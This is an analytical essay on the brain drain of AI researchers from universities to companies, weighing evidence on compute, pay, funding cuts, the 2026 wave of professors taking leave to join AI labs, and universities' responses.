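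The standard example is Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's work on AI ethics. Jurowetzki and colleagues recount that Google dismissed her in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. By February 2021 nearly 7,000 people, including 2,695 Google employees, had signed a letter supporting her. The paper was still published, with Emily Bender, a university professor, as its first author.

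A related fear is that research questions become narrower. Ahmed and Wahed compared the abstracts of papers published between 2012 and 2018 at AAAI, a large general AI conference. Companies used deep learning terms most, while universities ranked 301 to 500 wrote more about older methods that run on ordinary computers and about the cost of computing. These universities seem to have been adapting to scarce GPUs, though they might also have been slower to adopt a new technique. In Coakley and colleagues' data, purely theoretical papers fell from 10 percent of the total in 2014 to 6 percent in 2024, although their number rose about sixfold.

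Poleg finds in *Corporate Participation in AI Research by Topic* that the company share of research varies widely by topic. These studies offer little help with safety research, where the comparison would matter most, because they sort papers mainly by technique or conference and safety work is spread across all of them. Based on incentives, Besiroglu and colleagues expect companies to be better at testing a system in real use and academics to be better at publishing its weaknesses. They want public computing programmes to favour safety and interpretability (the study of how a model works inside).

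Others see in the same facts a useful division of labour, in which companies build large models and universities analyse them. Ahmed and Wahed, though alarmed, cite research on simultaneous discoveries by Bikard, Vakili and Teodoridis, who found that academics working with industry produced more follow-up papers and attributed this to specialisation. Gelles and colleagues point to several cases where researchers later reproduced a company's results with less money or a smaller model.

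Open-weight models make this arrangement plausible now. Sebastian Raschka calculates in How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models? (December 2026) that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A student studying how language models store facts, or why they make things up, loses very little by working on a model three months behind the best, and few students could have trained a comparable one themselves.

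Relying on open-weight models works less well for questions about a particular product. A fault in Kimi may not exist in Claude or GPT, because different companies train on different data with different methods, and only the company can see how its model behaves with millions of users. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore recommend independent audits and "structured access", in which a company lets approved outsiders examine a closed model under agreed rules. Relying on open weights also lets companies decide which models researchers can study, and companies can stop releasing them. Large open-weight models are free to download, but running one can take more than the four GPUs a typical academic has.

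Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* argues that the old division of labour between industry and academia is already disappearing as a few companies come to dominate the whole field. That is a fair objection to the traditional division, in which universities did basic research and companies applied it. The division built on open weights can continue even if companies do basic research, as long as they keep releasing models.

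### Proposals to conferences

Conferences decide what counts as a good paper, so they could change some of this without any new money. *The Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes three norms:

- benchmark tracks for research that uses little compute;
- mandatory lightweight baselines, so that a paper compares its method with a cheap alternative;
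- standard reporting of the compute and energy behind each result.

The paper also rejects the common view that cheaper hardware or occasional cloud credits will solve the problem unaided.

Four of the five conferences studied by Coakley and colleagues introduced reproducibility checklists between 2019 and 2023, asking authors whether they had shared code, described their data and so on. Reporting improved faster after the checklist than before in only 15 of 35 combinations of conference and checklist item, about what chance would produce. Hardware was the exception, and at NeurIPS the share of papers describing their hardware rose by 0.8 points a year before the checklist and 11.7 points a year after it. Authors would therefore probably comply with a rule on reporting compute, but the figures would need checking, since many authors surveyed by Hao and colleagues had used more GPUs than their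 papers stated.

The lightweight baseline is harder to defend, because it could take up people's time, which is what academics are shortest of. Researchers surveyed by Gelles and colleagues rated people above computing, and they expected compute to matter less in future: 59 percent strongly agreed that it had driven progress over the past decade, and 40 percent that it would over the next. The baseline uses few GPU-hours, but somebody has to choose it, tune it fairly and write it up, which could take a student weeks. A company team can give that job to an engineer, but in a university lab with one funded student, it takes time from the student's own experiments.

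## Natural experiments on pay, funding cuts and departing professors

The records described so far fit the view that pay and computing caused the departures, but they would also fit if computing played no part. Many people treat the cause as obvious. "The mechanism is no mystery," Nithya Ruff wrote in the Linux Foundation's 2026 essay, which names pay and then computing.

Suppose, for example, that a country has 100 machine-learning professors, 20 of them highly cited. Each year companies hire away 20 percent of the highly cited professors and 5 percent of the rest, and nobody's choice depends on GPUs. If 15 of the highly cited professors and 25 of the others do research that needs a lot of computing, then 10.6 percent of those 40 leave each year, against 6.3 percent of the other 60. An analyst who saw only research topics and departures would conclude that needing GPUs makes people 70 percent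 more likely to leave.

When Jurowetzki and colleagues adjusted for citations, their 76 percent figure for deep-learning researchers fell to 19 percent. Analysts cannot adjust for things that no database records, such as ambition, debts, a partner's job or a recruiter's private opinion. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because a professor who plans to leave may stop writing grant proposals and then be short of computing by the time they go.

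An ideal experiment would assign researchers' pay or GPUs by lottery. Nobody has done that, but economists have found a few situations that come closer to it than simply comparing researchers who leave universities with those who stay.

### What scientists pay to publish

The economist Scott Stern, in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), asked whether jobs that let people do open science, mostly publishing, pay less than jobs that don't. Comparing salaries across people is misleading because able scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Stern therefore compared the job offers that each postdoctoral biologist received with one another. He first circulated the study in 1999, so the offers date from the 1990s.

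The invented offers below show why this matters.

| | Offers that allow publishing | Offers that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger scientist | $90,000 and $90,000 | $110,000 |
| Weaker scientist | $50,000 | $60,000 and $60,000 |
| Average of the column | $76,667 | $76,667 |

Each scientist would have to give up 17 or 18 percent of their pay for the freedom to publish, though that freedom seems to cost nothing when averaged over everybody. Stern's regression also compares offers made to the same scientist. It gives each scientist a separate constant, called a fixed effect, which absorbs whatever all the employers agree on about that person. He found that jobs that allowed publishing paid less, even among offers from outside universities, but this finding depends critically on the fixed effects.

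According to the Schneier on Security essay mentioned earlier, company jobs that allow publication pay about 20 percent less than those that don't. If the same discount applied to a whole university career, a new assistant professor's $128,000 salary would be as attractive as a company salary of up to $160,000 in a job without publishing.

In the Census-linked records, the pay cut-off for the top tenth of AI researchers in 2001 was 22 percent lower in universities than in industry, a gap that a discount like Stern's could roughly cover. By 2021 it was 64 percent lower, at $185,700 compared with $517,300. A 20 percent discount would make the university figure worth about $232,000. Researchers who cared about open science as much as before could still have found the university offer too low. The two cut-offs describe different people, so this is only a rough comparison, but the discount is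 far too small to close the gap at the top.

Universities may be able to pay researchers more than a fifth less than companies do and still attract them. The discount also appears among company jobs, so it measures only the pay that researchers give up for openness, while a professorship also offers tenure and a free choice of topic. Teaching and grant writing make a professorship less attractive. The discount is a market price rather than the most that researchers would give up, so those who care most about publishing would presumably accept a bigger one.

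Stern's method assumes that different employers value the same person about equally, so any difference between their offers comes from the job. That is doubtful for frontier labs. If a person's skill is worth a lot to a company, the company may both offer an enormous salary and keep the work secret for that reason, so the high pay isn't compensation for secrecy. This was uncommon for biologists in the 1990s, but it now applies to people who know how to train large models. The 20 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how much extra a frontier lab has to pay researchers to accept secrecy.

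### What a sudden federal cut does

In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA reduced its funding for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million. One reason the government cited was higher corporate funding of university research, which assumes that company money is a fair substitute. Babina, He and colleagues tested that assumption across many fields in *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023).

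They had records of every research grant at 22 US universities from 2001 to 2017, including everyone the grants paid, and linked these people to tax records, patents and papers. Federal grant programmes each have a code, usually for a narrow field such as cardiovascular disease research. The team looked for codes that met three conditions:

1. Total federal funding under the code fell by at least 40 percent in one year.
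2. It later returned to its earlier level.
3. It had not moved by more than 30 percent in either direction in the two years before.

Sixty-one codes qualified. The team compared about 1,300 people who had received more than half of their funding from one of those codes with 16,700 people who relied on 210 codes that never had such a fall. Akcigit and colleagues used the same design, difference-in-differences, to study job moves. Temporary cuts suit it because they usually come from budget politics and not from a field running out of ideas.

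Funding under the codes fell by half on average and recovered within three years, but the researchers' own federal funding fell by 28 percent and stayed down, because some of them needed a new grant in the year of the cut. Private funding, which includes money from non-profits as well as companies, rose by 29 percent in fields that had any. This replaced only part of the loss, and total funding fell by 14 percent.

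The table shows the effects per person per year.

| Outcome | Average | Change after a cut | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works at a high-tech firm in its first year | 0.23% | −0.18 points | −80% |
| Is an inventor on a patent | 0.23% | +0.26 points | about +110% |
| Papers published | 0.30 | −0.05 | −15% |
| Basic-research papers | 0.085 | −0.022 | −26% |
| Papers that a patent later cites | 0.043 | +0.012 | +29% |
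| Works at a university | 50% | about −15 points | −30% |

The professors wrote about 18 percent fewer papers, and the losses were mostly in basic research and in highly cited work. Most of the extra patents were cited by few later patents. Babina and colleagues explain both changes by the terms of the funding. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish their findings or start a company with them, while company contracts tend to give the sponsor broad rights. Of the patents that went to private firms, more than 40 percent went to a firm that was funding the research, compared with the 1.6 percent expected by chance.

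The last row is the most relevant to brain drain. Cuts in research money pushed people out of universities. Because the timing of the cuts was unrelated to the individual researchers, this is better evidence of cause than the surveys or wage records. The cuts made people more likely to join new firms in general, a category that includes coffee shops and one-person businesses, but less likely to join new high-tech firms. They had no consistent effect on moves to older companies and no significant effect on pay. Contrary to the popular story, the leavers look more like people who lost a job than people who got a better offer.

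The start-up figure is the least certain. It includes anyone who works at a high-tech firm in its first year, even as an ordinary employee. At a rate of 0.23 percent, about three in 1,300 people would make such a move each year. The 95 percent range for the effect runs from a 13 percent fall to a fall of more than 100 percent, which is impossible.

The design again requires the two groups to have been on parallel trends, and the evidence for that is good. Before the cuts, the groups were similar and their funding, patents and start-ups were not diverging. Private companies in the same technical areas did not show the same changes. The precision of the results is more doubtful, because the main estimates treat each person as a separate piece of evidence, though everyone on a programme had the same cut. If most of the 1,300 came from a few large programmes, the true uncertainty could be well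 above the published margins.

#### How far this carries over to machine learning

Computer science is one of the 17 kinds of department in the data, but the effects came mainly from engineering and biomedical research. The publication results use PubMed, a biomedical database that leaves out nearly all machine-learning conferences. NSF puts all its computing research under one code, and its computing budget did not fall by 40 percent in any of those years. Machine-learning researchers who depended on NSF were therefore probably in the comparison group, if they were in the study at all.

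The same general mechanism should apply in machine learning, where professors also pay students from grants. The people who leave would probably go to different jobs, though. A biology postdoc whose funding ends has few rich employers to turn to and a machine-learning postdoc has several, so the same cut might push out more people and send them to better-paid jobs. Company money is also easier to find in AI, so the shift from federal to private funding could be larger. The White House's 2027 request would cut the budget of NSF's computing directorate by 63 percent, well past the study's threshold, though Congress rejected a request for the same amount a year earlier.

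Delayed funding can do some of the same damage as a cut. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied late funding from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Related work cited by Babina and colleagues found that late renewals of these grants led staff, postdocs and graduate students to look for jobs elsewhere. Delays are harder on small labs with a single grant, because large labs can cover the gap from other grants.

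### Students at universities that lost AI professors

Professors' departures can also serve as a natural experiment. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied what happened to students after AI professors left North American universities. They measured the harm to students by the start-ups that graduates founded, which is unusual, but the data are public.

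They searched LinkedIn for AI professors, using job titles and the names of conference reviewers, and ended with 4,086 profiles. Between 2004 and 2018, 211 of the tenured or tenure-track professors took up work outside academia. Of these, 149 went to companies and 62 founded start-ups. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. Seventy of the 211 also kept a university post. The number leaving rose from one in 2004 to 40 in 2018. At universities that lost AI professors, those who left accounted for about 5 percent of AI professors' citations in 2005–2011 and almost 19 percent in 2018.

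Despite that growth, the average university lost only about 1 percent of its AI professors a year, close to the 1.1 percent for researchers over 40 in the wage records. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the LinkedIn search found only about 71 percent of the AI professors at four universities where Gofman and Jin checked it. According to the Linux Foundation essay, Uber hired roughly 40 researchers from Carnegie Mellon's robotics programme in 2015. In Gofman and Jin's data, Uber hired six AI professors from all of North America in fifteen years, so most of the 40 were probably not professors.

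For the student data, they used Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, to find 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and then founded AI companies. For each university and graduation year, they related the number of founders to the share of AI professors who had left in the preceding years. The regression controls for permanent differences between universities, changes common to all of them in a given year, and each computing department's changing rank.

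The table shows how the number of founders changes when the departure rate is one standard deviation higher.

| Departures counted | Change in founders | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured, 4–6 years before graduation | −5% | yes |
| Tenured, 1–3 years before | −2% | no |
| Untenured, 4–6 years before | about 0 | no |
| Untenured, 1–3 years before | −3% | no |
| Deep-learning professors, 1–6 years before | −6% | yes |
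| Other AI professors, 1–6 years before | −2% | no |

The effect was also stronger at universities with a top-10 computing department, and among master's and PhD graduates than among people with only a bachelor's degree. For students who founded companies, a one-standard-deviation rise in departures of tenured professors four to six years before graduation was associated with 20 percent less early funding, or $1.66 million off an average of $8.32 million. That estimate is based on only 238 founder-firm pairs.

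The professors whose departures mattered most had left before many of the students arrived. Gofman and Jin argue that students who overlapped with a professor had already learned something from them, while later students never got the chance. The evidence for a difference by seniority is limited. Over the full six years, the estimate for untenured professors is about two-thirds of the one for tenured professors, and it is too imprecise to distinguish from either the tenured estimate or zero.

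The 5 percent figure implies a surprisingly large effect per professor. A standard deviation here is 1.2 percent of the faculty a year for three years, or about a quarter of one person in an average group of seven AI professors. If one tenured professor left such a group, the same estimate would imply about 0.3 fewer founders in each graduating year, compared with an average of 0.67. One person's teaching seems unlikely to account for almost half of a university's AI founders, so departures may also be a sign of other problems.

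#### Did the professors leave departments already in decline?

Professors may leave because their department is getting worse, and a worsening department would produce fewer founders whether or not they stayed. Gofman and Jin take this worry seriously and offer several checks:

- Graduates of the same universities did not found significantly fewer non-AI technology companies, as they would if the whole university were in trouble.
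- 87 percent of the AI founders set up in a different city from their university, and the effect was stronger for them, so a local economic slump is an unlikely cause.
- Universities that lost professors went on enrolling as many AI PhD students with prestigious fellowships as before, so the best applicants do not seem to have stayed away.
- Money raised by the departed professors' own start-ups did not predict fewer student founders, which counts against the idea that the professors hired away the students who would have started companies.

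The first check is weaker than it looks for the number of founders. The estimate is −1.5 for non-AI founders, with a 95 percent range from −5.1 to +2.1, and −2.3 for AI founders, so the number of non-AI founders could easily have fallen by as much. The check is stronger for funding. The non-AI estimate for the same early tenured departures is almost exactly zero, and its range rules out a fall of more than about 10 percent, compared with the 20 percent fall found for AI companies.

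Even if the departures were unrelated to the number of non-AI founders, they might not have caused the drop in AI founders. A university could fall behind in AI alone, perhaps because it stopped hiring in the field, and then lose its AI professors and later its AI founders. The control for the department's rank could miss this because it covers computing as a whole. The long delay doesn't rule it out either, since a slow decline would keep reducing the number of founders for years after the professors left. The main results also don't test whether founder numbers were already falling before the departures, as Babina and colleagues could do with their funding cuts.

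The fellowship check is also fairly coarse, because 424 winners over 84 universities and nine years is about one per university every two years. Still, it suggests that the cohorts did form. This counts against the strongest conclusion people have drawn from the study, the Linux Foundation essay's claim that the damage compounds "across cohorts that never form". Some cohort members seem to have been less likely to start AI companies, but they may have joined existing ones instead, which is not obviously a loss to them.

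The study also leaves the cause of the departures unclear, because it doesn't test the possible reasons against each other. Gofman and Jin say that pay, data and computing drew the professors out, and cite the success of the professors' own start-ups, which raised $23 million on average in under two years. About a fifth of the start-ups were bought.

### Computing time as an experiment

A better test of the effect of computing itself would be to follow NAIRR applicants who were narrowly accepted or narrowly rejected, as suggested earlier. Boudou and McKeon (2024) have already done something similar in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, which uses the allocation process of XSEDE, the NSF programme that preceded ACCESS, to isolate how limits on computing affect scientific output. *Powering Innovation* finds that high-performance computing platforms have a significant effect on how efficiently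 universities innovate. Both studies measure what researchers produce, but neither tracks where they go to work.

More computing may not help every field. HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015) reported that a Clemson University team led by Amy Apon compared universities that had one of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers with universities that didn't. Chemistry departments with a supercomputer were twice as efficient and civil engineering departments had a 35 percent advantage, but computer science departments had no advantage. The study predates large language models, and it compared whole universities, which differ in many other ways.

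Evidence from current language-processing research is more relevant, though it is only correlational. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted the GPUs listed in papers from the field's three main conferences between 2020 and 2025. For papers from 2020 to 2023, the fifth with the most powerful hardware had 84 to 90 percent of the reported GPU capability but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. A tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 points in a paper's citation percentile among papers on the same topic from the same year. Adding GPU capability to the statistical model explained only 0.4 percent more of the variation. Hao and colleagues also found only a modest link between the number of GPUs and citations, though the link was stronger for total computing power.

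This does not prove that academics lose little by having few GPUs. Only 38.5 percent of the papers in Chen and colleagues' collection stated both the model and the number of GPUs. Like Hao and colleagues' survey, the collection also leaves out ideas that students dropped for lack of chips, and comparing papers within topics doesn't capture the effect on researchers who switched to topics that need fewer GPUs. If good teams do good work with the GPUs they have, the link between GPUs and citations will be weak even if more GPUs would have let them do something better.

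### Separating computing from pay

No known study isolates the effect of access to computing power on the choice between a PhD, a professorship and a company job. Companies offer pay and chips together, which makes their effects hard to separate, though less so in some of these decisions than in others.

PhD admissions may be the easiest place to study the effect of computing resources, because stipends differ much less between programmes than salaries do between universities and companies. A student with several offers often chooses between similar incomes and very different computing clusters. Comparing programmes before and after a cluster opened would show whether computing attracts students, but not whether it attracts people who would otherwise have gone straight to a company, since universities have no record of people who never apply.

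The clusters that Harvard, Princeton and the University of Texas at Austin acquired in 2023 and 2024 offer a possible test of whether access to compute affects professors' departures. An analyst could compare departures among professors who train models with those among theorists at the same university, before and after the chips arrived. This would cancel out the effect of a general pay rise, but not of one aimed at professors who train models, which a university worried enough to buy a cluster might well offer. Very few universities have acquired such clusters and professors rarely leave, so collecting enough cases would take years.

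For new PhDs choosing among employers, Stern's method needs only one more question. A researcher could ask AI graduates for every offer they received, with the salary, the right to publish and the number of GPUs per researcher, and fit:

log(salary) = person's constant + *a* × (may publish) + *b* × log(GPUs per researcher)

*b* measures how much pay people give up for computing. If *b* were −0.05, a graduate would accept about 11 percent less pay for ten times as many GPUs. The same graduates could also report their university offers, so that tenure-track jobs could be measured on the same scale.

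The doubt about Stern's biologists would apply even more strongly here, because the company that most wants a person is likely to offer them both the highest salary and the most chips. *b* could therefore come out positive even if everybody would accept lower pay for more computing. A survey with invented offers avoids this problem because its designer sets the salary and the number of chips independently, but people might choose differently if the offers were real.

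## The departures of 2026 and the reasons given

Wage and publication records show that researchers moved, but not why. In 2026, well-known professors in several fields joined AI companies within a few months of one another, so reporters could ask many departing researchers for their reasons.

### How many left

The Atlantic counted at least 22 professors from leading US universities who had gone to frontier labs in 2026, many of them on two-year leave. It also roughly counted more than 80 current and former professors at four AI companies, a figure 爱范儿 repeated in Chinese on 30 July. The larger number can include people who moved years ago, so it doesn't show how many left in 2026.

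The Information, a technology news site, published the other widely repeated account in July. 张's Chinese summary of that report, *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, names four people. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta in July, and Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic the same month. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California had gone to Google DeepMind on leave in March. 张 says that departures have sped up but gives no figures for earlier years, relying instead on Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, who said they had risen sharply.

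Both outlets listed only the moves they knew about, so their counts are minimums. An assistant professor who quietly leaves a little-known department, for example, is unlikely to make the news. The lists also cannot show a trend without an equally thorough search for departures in earlier years. The table shows them alongside two counts discussed earlier.

| Who counted | Who is in the count | Period | Number |
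|---|---|---|---|
| The Atlantic | Professors from leading US universities who went to frontier labs | 2026 | at least 22 |
| The Atlantic | Current and former professors at four AI companies | any year | more than 80 |
| Gofman and Jin | North American AI professors who joined any company or founded one | 2018 | 40 |
| Computing Research Association | Computing professors who took any non-academic post, in 109 departments | 2025 | 20 |

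The 2018 figure is nearly twice The Atlantic's figure for 2026, though it covers more universities and every kind of company. The 20 departures in 2025 made up 7.5 percent of faculty losses, but departments probably left professors on leave out of that count, while The Atlantic included them. So the 2026 figure might represent a large rise or no rise.

Departments in the Computing Research Association's survey had 4,220 tenure-track faculty in 2024–25. If all 22 professors were computer scientists, they would be about one in 190 of that total. Several of the best-known professors who left that year were not, so the loss to computing is smaller. As with the 2025 losses, the share would be several times larger among AI professors alone, and most of the losses would be in the leading departments.

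### How leave works

Stanford lets tenured professors take two years of unpaid leave in every seven to work in the private sector, according to The News International. It allows longer absences for government work, as when Condoleezza Rice, a former provost, became Secretary of State. Under the private-sector rule, a professor who left in September 2026 would have to return or resign by September 2028. If all tenured professors used the full allowance, 29 percent of them would be away at any time.

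Professors on leave stop teaching, but their PhD students still need an adviser. Some professors keep meeting their students every week or two, and others hand them over to a colleague. If a federal grant pays the students, the university must get the agency's approval before the principal investigator steps away from the project for more than three months. A company contract may also prevent an adviser from answering some of a student's questions.

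According to 爱范儿, The Atlantic's reporters found students whose courses had suddenly stopped because the professor had gone on leave to an AI company. One of Koyejo's PhD students at Stanford had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. 张 reported that it was unclear whether Koyejo would continue to teach. A two-year leave is 40 percent of a five-year PhD, so a student whose adviser leaves at the wrong moment may do most of a thesis without them.

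Gonzalez said that professors on leave should pick up technical experience in a company and bring it back to the classroom, but he expects most of his colleagues now on leave to stay in industry. Ben Levinstein, an associate professor of philosophy at Illinois, decided while on leave at Anthropic to give up his university post in the autumn of 2026, according to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026). In the wage records, most people who moved to industry also stayed there, though few of them were professors on leave.

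If a university refused leave, some professors who might have returned would probably resign instead. But while a professor is on leave, the university usually can't hire a permanent replacement, so it may have to wait two years after the professor goes before it can advertise the job.

### What the leavers said

Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, gave the reason that best fits the popular claim. 爱范儿 reports that when she joined DeepMind, in an earlier move, she said that research on the safety of frontier systems needed data, compute and a budget. Gonzalez, who has stayed at Berkeley, similarly said it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and return to working with graduate students who have very little equipment.

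Aaron Chatterji, who is on leave from Duke University to work as OpenAI's chief economist, stresses influence. According to Tiku, he wrote that by publishing quickly, his team helps policymakers and business leaders act while they still have time to decide. This speed is an advantage over economics journals, where an article can take years to appear, and it has little to do with GPUs.

These statements are decent evidence that some people move for compute and others for influence. They don't show how common either motive is. Reporters interview famous people, and somebody who has just changed jobs has good reason to mention research needs and leave out the money. Hinton gave his financial reasons more than a decade after his move.

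The reason people give for leaving may also be true but incomplete. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, announced on 27 July that she was leaving because she was exhausted. Two days later, she was reported to be joining OpenAI to lead research on AI that improves itself, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), a Chinese article on the competition for AI researchers. She may well have been exhausted, but anyone classifying departures by the first announcement would have listed hers under "health". The same article reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned staff that more and more recruits were coming for the money rather than the mission. He sees many more recruits than any reporter does, but he was talking about recruits in general, not professors specifically.

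The Atlantic could improve on this evidence fairly easily. It evidently has more than 80 names, and it could ask all of them the same few questions, including whether they would have left for the same pay and no extra compute. Some would not reply and others would make their motives sound better than they were, but the magazine could then report what share of the whole group gave each answer.

### Economists, mathematicians and a philosopher

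A shortage of compute is a weak explanation for many of the year's best-known moves. Tiku reported that Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the top prize in mathematics and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Three economists moved between May and July. Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia went to Anthropic, and Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago went to Google. All four were on leave from their universities.

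Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar, became head of Anthropic's policy work shortly after taking over a Stanford research centre for the behavioural sciences. According to Social Science Space (2026), the chair of the centre's board said the move surprised everyone. 新智元 also reports that Jelani Nelson, who headed Berkeley's computer science division, joined Anthropic in July. With Levinstein and the four people on The Information's list, that makes eleven academics, six of whom work in economics, mathematics, philosophy or law. Reporters like surprising moves, so the true proportion from these fields is probably lower, but six people is enough to show that something else also attracts academics.

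Company data may matter to economists the way GPUs matter to computer scientists. Only OpenAI can see what hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT, so a professor who wants to study this depends on what the company releases. Tiku lists data among the attractions, along with computing resources, better pay, possible stock options and the chance to work on a problem that many people consider urgent.

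The data may be less useful than they look from outside. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left the company in May, told Tiku that conversations with a chatbot do not show whether a worker is about to lose a job, and that finding out requires watching a company redesign its work. An economist who left a university for the data might therefore find better evidence in ordinary firms, which will also talk to university researchers.

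Economists also give up some freedom to publish. Brad Carson, a former president of the University of Tulsa, said that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers would not let them publish. He did not name the companies, so nobody can check this. But Anthropic and employees of other AI firms fund the political group he leads, so he has no obvious reason to invent a complaint against the industry, which makes his claim somewhat more believable. Jack Clark, who runs Anthropic's internal think tank, says that its research improves the public's data even when the results are bad news about AI.

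Lost grants may have pushed neuroscientists out of universities. Semafor's *Now hiring neuroscientists for AI* cites an estimate by The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, that the National Institutes of Health had cut $323 million in neuroscience grants by June 2025. AI companies were hiring more neuroscientists over the same period. Departures caused by lost grants would fit the finding by Babina and colleagues that funding cuts push researchers out of universities.

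### The reported star offers

The largest pay offers reported in the press came from Meta in 2025. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that the company offered up to hundreds of millions of dollars to individual researchers at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other competitors. The essay by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier on Schneier on Security cites a reported Meta offer of $250 million over four years to one researcher, who had co-founded a start-up.

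That comes to $62.5 million a year, about 24 times the inflation-adjusted pay cut-off for the top 1 percent of AI researchers in industry in 2021. It would pay about 300 full professors of computing the median nine-month salary.

These figures come from press reports of offers, not records of pay, and usually include unvested stock. Because the researchers already worked in industry, the offers are mostly evidence about competition between companies. Tiku gives no salary for any of the professors who moved in 2026. Professors who joined Anthropic that summer could hope to profit from its stock market listing in November, but the amount of stock each received is not public.

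Offers of this size may still affect people who never get one. Employers' forecasts for new computer science PhDs suggest that a PhD student who reads about these offers may overestimate what an ordinary research job pays. The offers also make professors less settled. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that the mere possibility of being hired can narrow what researchers study and recommend. He said that most people on his old floor at MIT had some thought of working at Anthropic in the future.

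### People who refused, and people who went back

Casper announced in May that he would never work for a big technology company. A friend who works in Congress had told him that lawmakers prefer to hear from experts with some connection to industry, and he thought this was a reason for some experts to have no such connection. He would still accept money from AI companies through a third party, because federal funding had become so uncertain.

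Bharat Chandar, of Stanford, and Frazier, of the University of Texas, also decided against jobs at the labs. Friends and colleagues had left both their universities. Chandar and Frazier use "Silicon Tower" for the companies where AI expertise is gathering. Their worry about losing independent experts is a reason for some people to refuse these jobs, but it may not persuade many, because each person who refuses gives up the whole salary and adds only a little to the supply of independent experts.

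Others like their university jobs. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) quotes a New York University professor who had received many offers from industry and said that his commitments to the university came first. Because he stayed, no dataset on departures includes him.

Some researchers return to their universities. Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI work at Google's cloud business, a move that Akcigit and colleagues list beside Hinton's as an early sign of the shift to industry. She went back to Stanford in 2018 and helped to found its institute for human-centred AI. Defenders of leave have her case in mind, but she left before the recent growth in pay and training runs, so it is of little help in predicting what this year's leavers will do.

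### What universities have tried

Universities have at least four ways to respond: higher pay, joint posts, better tools and an appeal to academic freedom.

Hardly any university could match the star offers, and Sanders and Schneier argue that none should try. They write that pay within universities has been growing more unequal for decades, and that a bidding war would favour the richest institutions, possibly with money from the same billionaires who back the technology companies. They would rather universities stayed committed to the public interest and supported researchers at every level. This seems like good advice about stars, but it leaves open whether a department should offer a strong new PhD $20,000 more. The department might be able to afford that, and it could matter when an ordinary company job pays about the same as an assistant professorship.

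Joint posts with companies let professors keep supervising students. Some professors in Fortune's article think such posts have become rarer, and one of them, Anasse Bari of New York University, blames the competition for researchers. Meta's research unit FAIR was one of the labs that used to allow joint posts, but Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) reports that Meta has since announced drastic cuts to it. A student can write a thesis with an adviser who works half-time at a company only if the company lets them publish, and the Stanford article also reports that DeepMind no longer publishes the technical details of its leading models.

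Universities have also begun to buy AI tools. Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, said the university signed an agreement with Anthropic over the summer to give students and professors access to Claude. She said this was not enough for AI research, that costs were rising and that most university leaders had the same worry. Anthropic is also hiring Stanford professors. 爱范儿 reports that OpenAI plans to give 100,000 university researchers free access to its best models, which would reduce costs but not universities' dependence on AI companies.

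Soule admitted she worries about losing professors, while the school's head of communications, Kristin Harlan, said ties with industry complement its mission. Soule's case for staying is that universities let people pursue long-term research without pressure for commercial results. The Linux Foundation essay gives a good example: the Berkeley labs that produced the widely used programs Spark and Ray planned in five-year periods. Such plans fit badly with professors taking two years of leave in every seven.

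Donors outside universities are also trying to keep researchers in them. The computer scientist and entrepreneur Andy Konwinski founded the Laude Institute to support open academic research in AI, according to Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025). In June 2026 he urged researchers not to work for the big technology companies, The Information reported. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these efforts keeps people in universities.

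### Whether to start a PhD now

Students face a similar choice earlier in their careers. AI now does part of the work that a PhD trains people to do, and a student who starts in 2026 will probably graduate in the early 2030s.

Phillip Isola, who leads an AI lab at MIT, argues for starting a PhD. His *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026) answers ten doubts that his students raise. One is that next year's AI will do their work better, and he replies that getting to next year's AI may require their work. He thinks people who work in public may have more influence on the future than people who work in secret. He also thinks a PhD suits a time of rapid change, because students are supposed to follow the frontier of knowledge and can move when it moves.

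He expects becoming an expert to take nearly as many hours in future as it used to, because the limit is the human brain and not the technology. He argues that people will still want humans who deeply understand each part of what AI does, so the training will keep its value even when AI is cleverer than the student. Chu (2026), in *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever*, adds that people "in the loop" who have fallen far behind the research frontier cannot correct an AI's mistakes, whatever their formal authority.

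I find this convincing as a reason for society to train experts, but less so as a reason for any particular student to become one. If everybody benefits from having people who can check AI systems, governments should pay for PhDs, but the student still needs a job afterward. Isola replies that the skills transfer to many kinds of work, which has been true so far.

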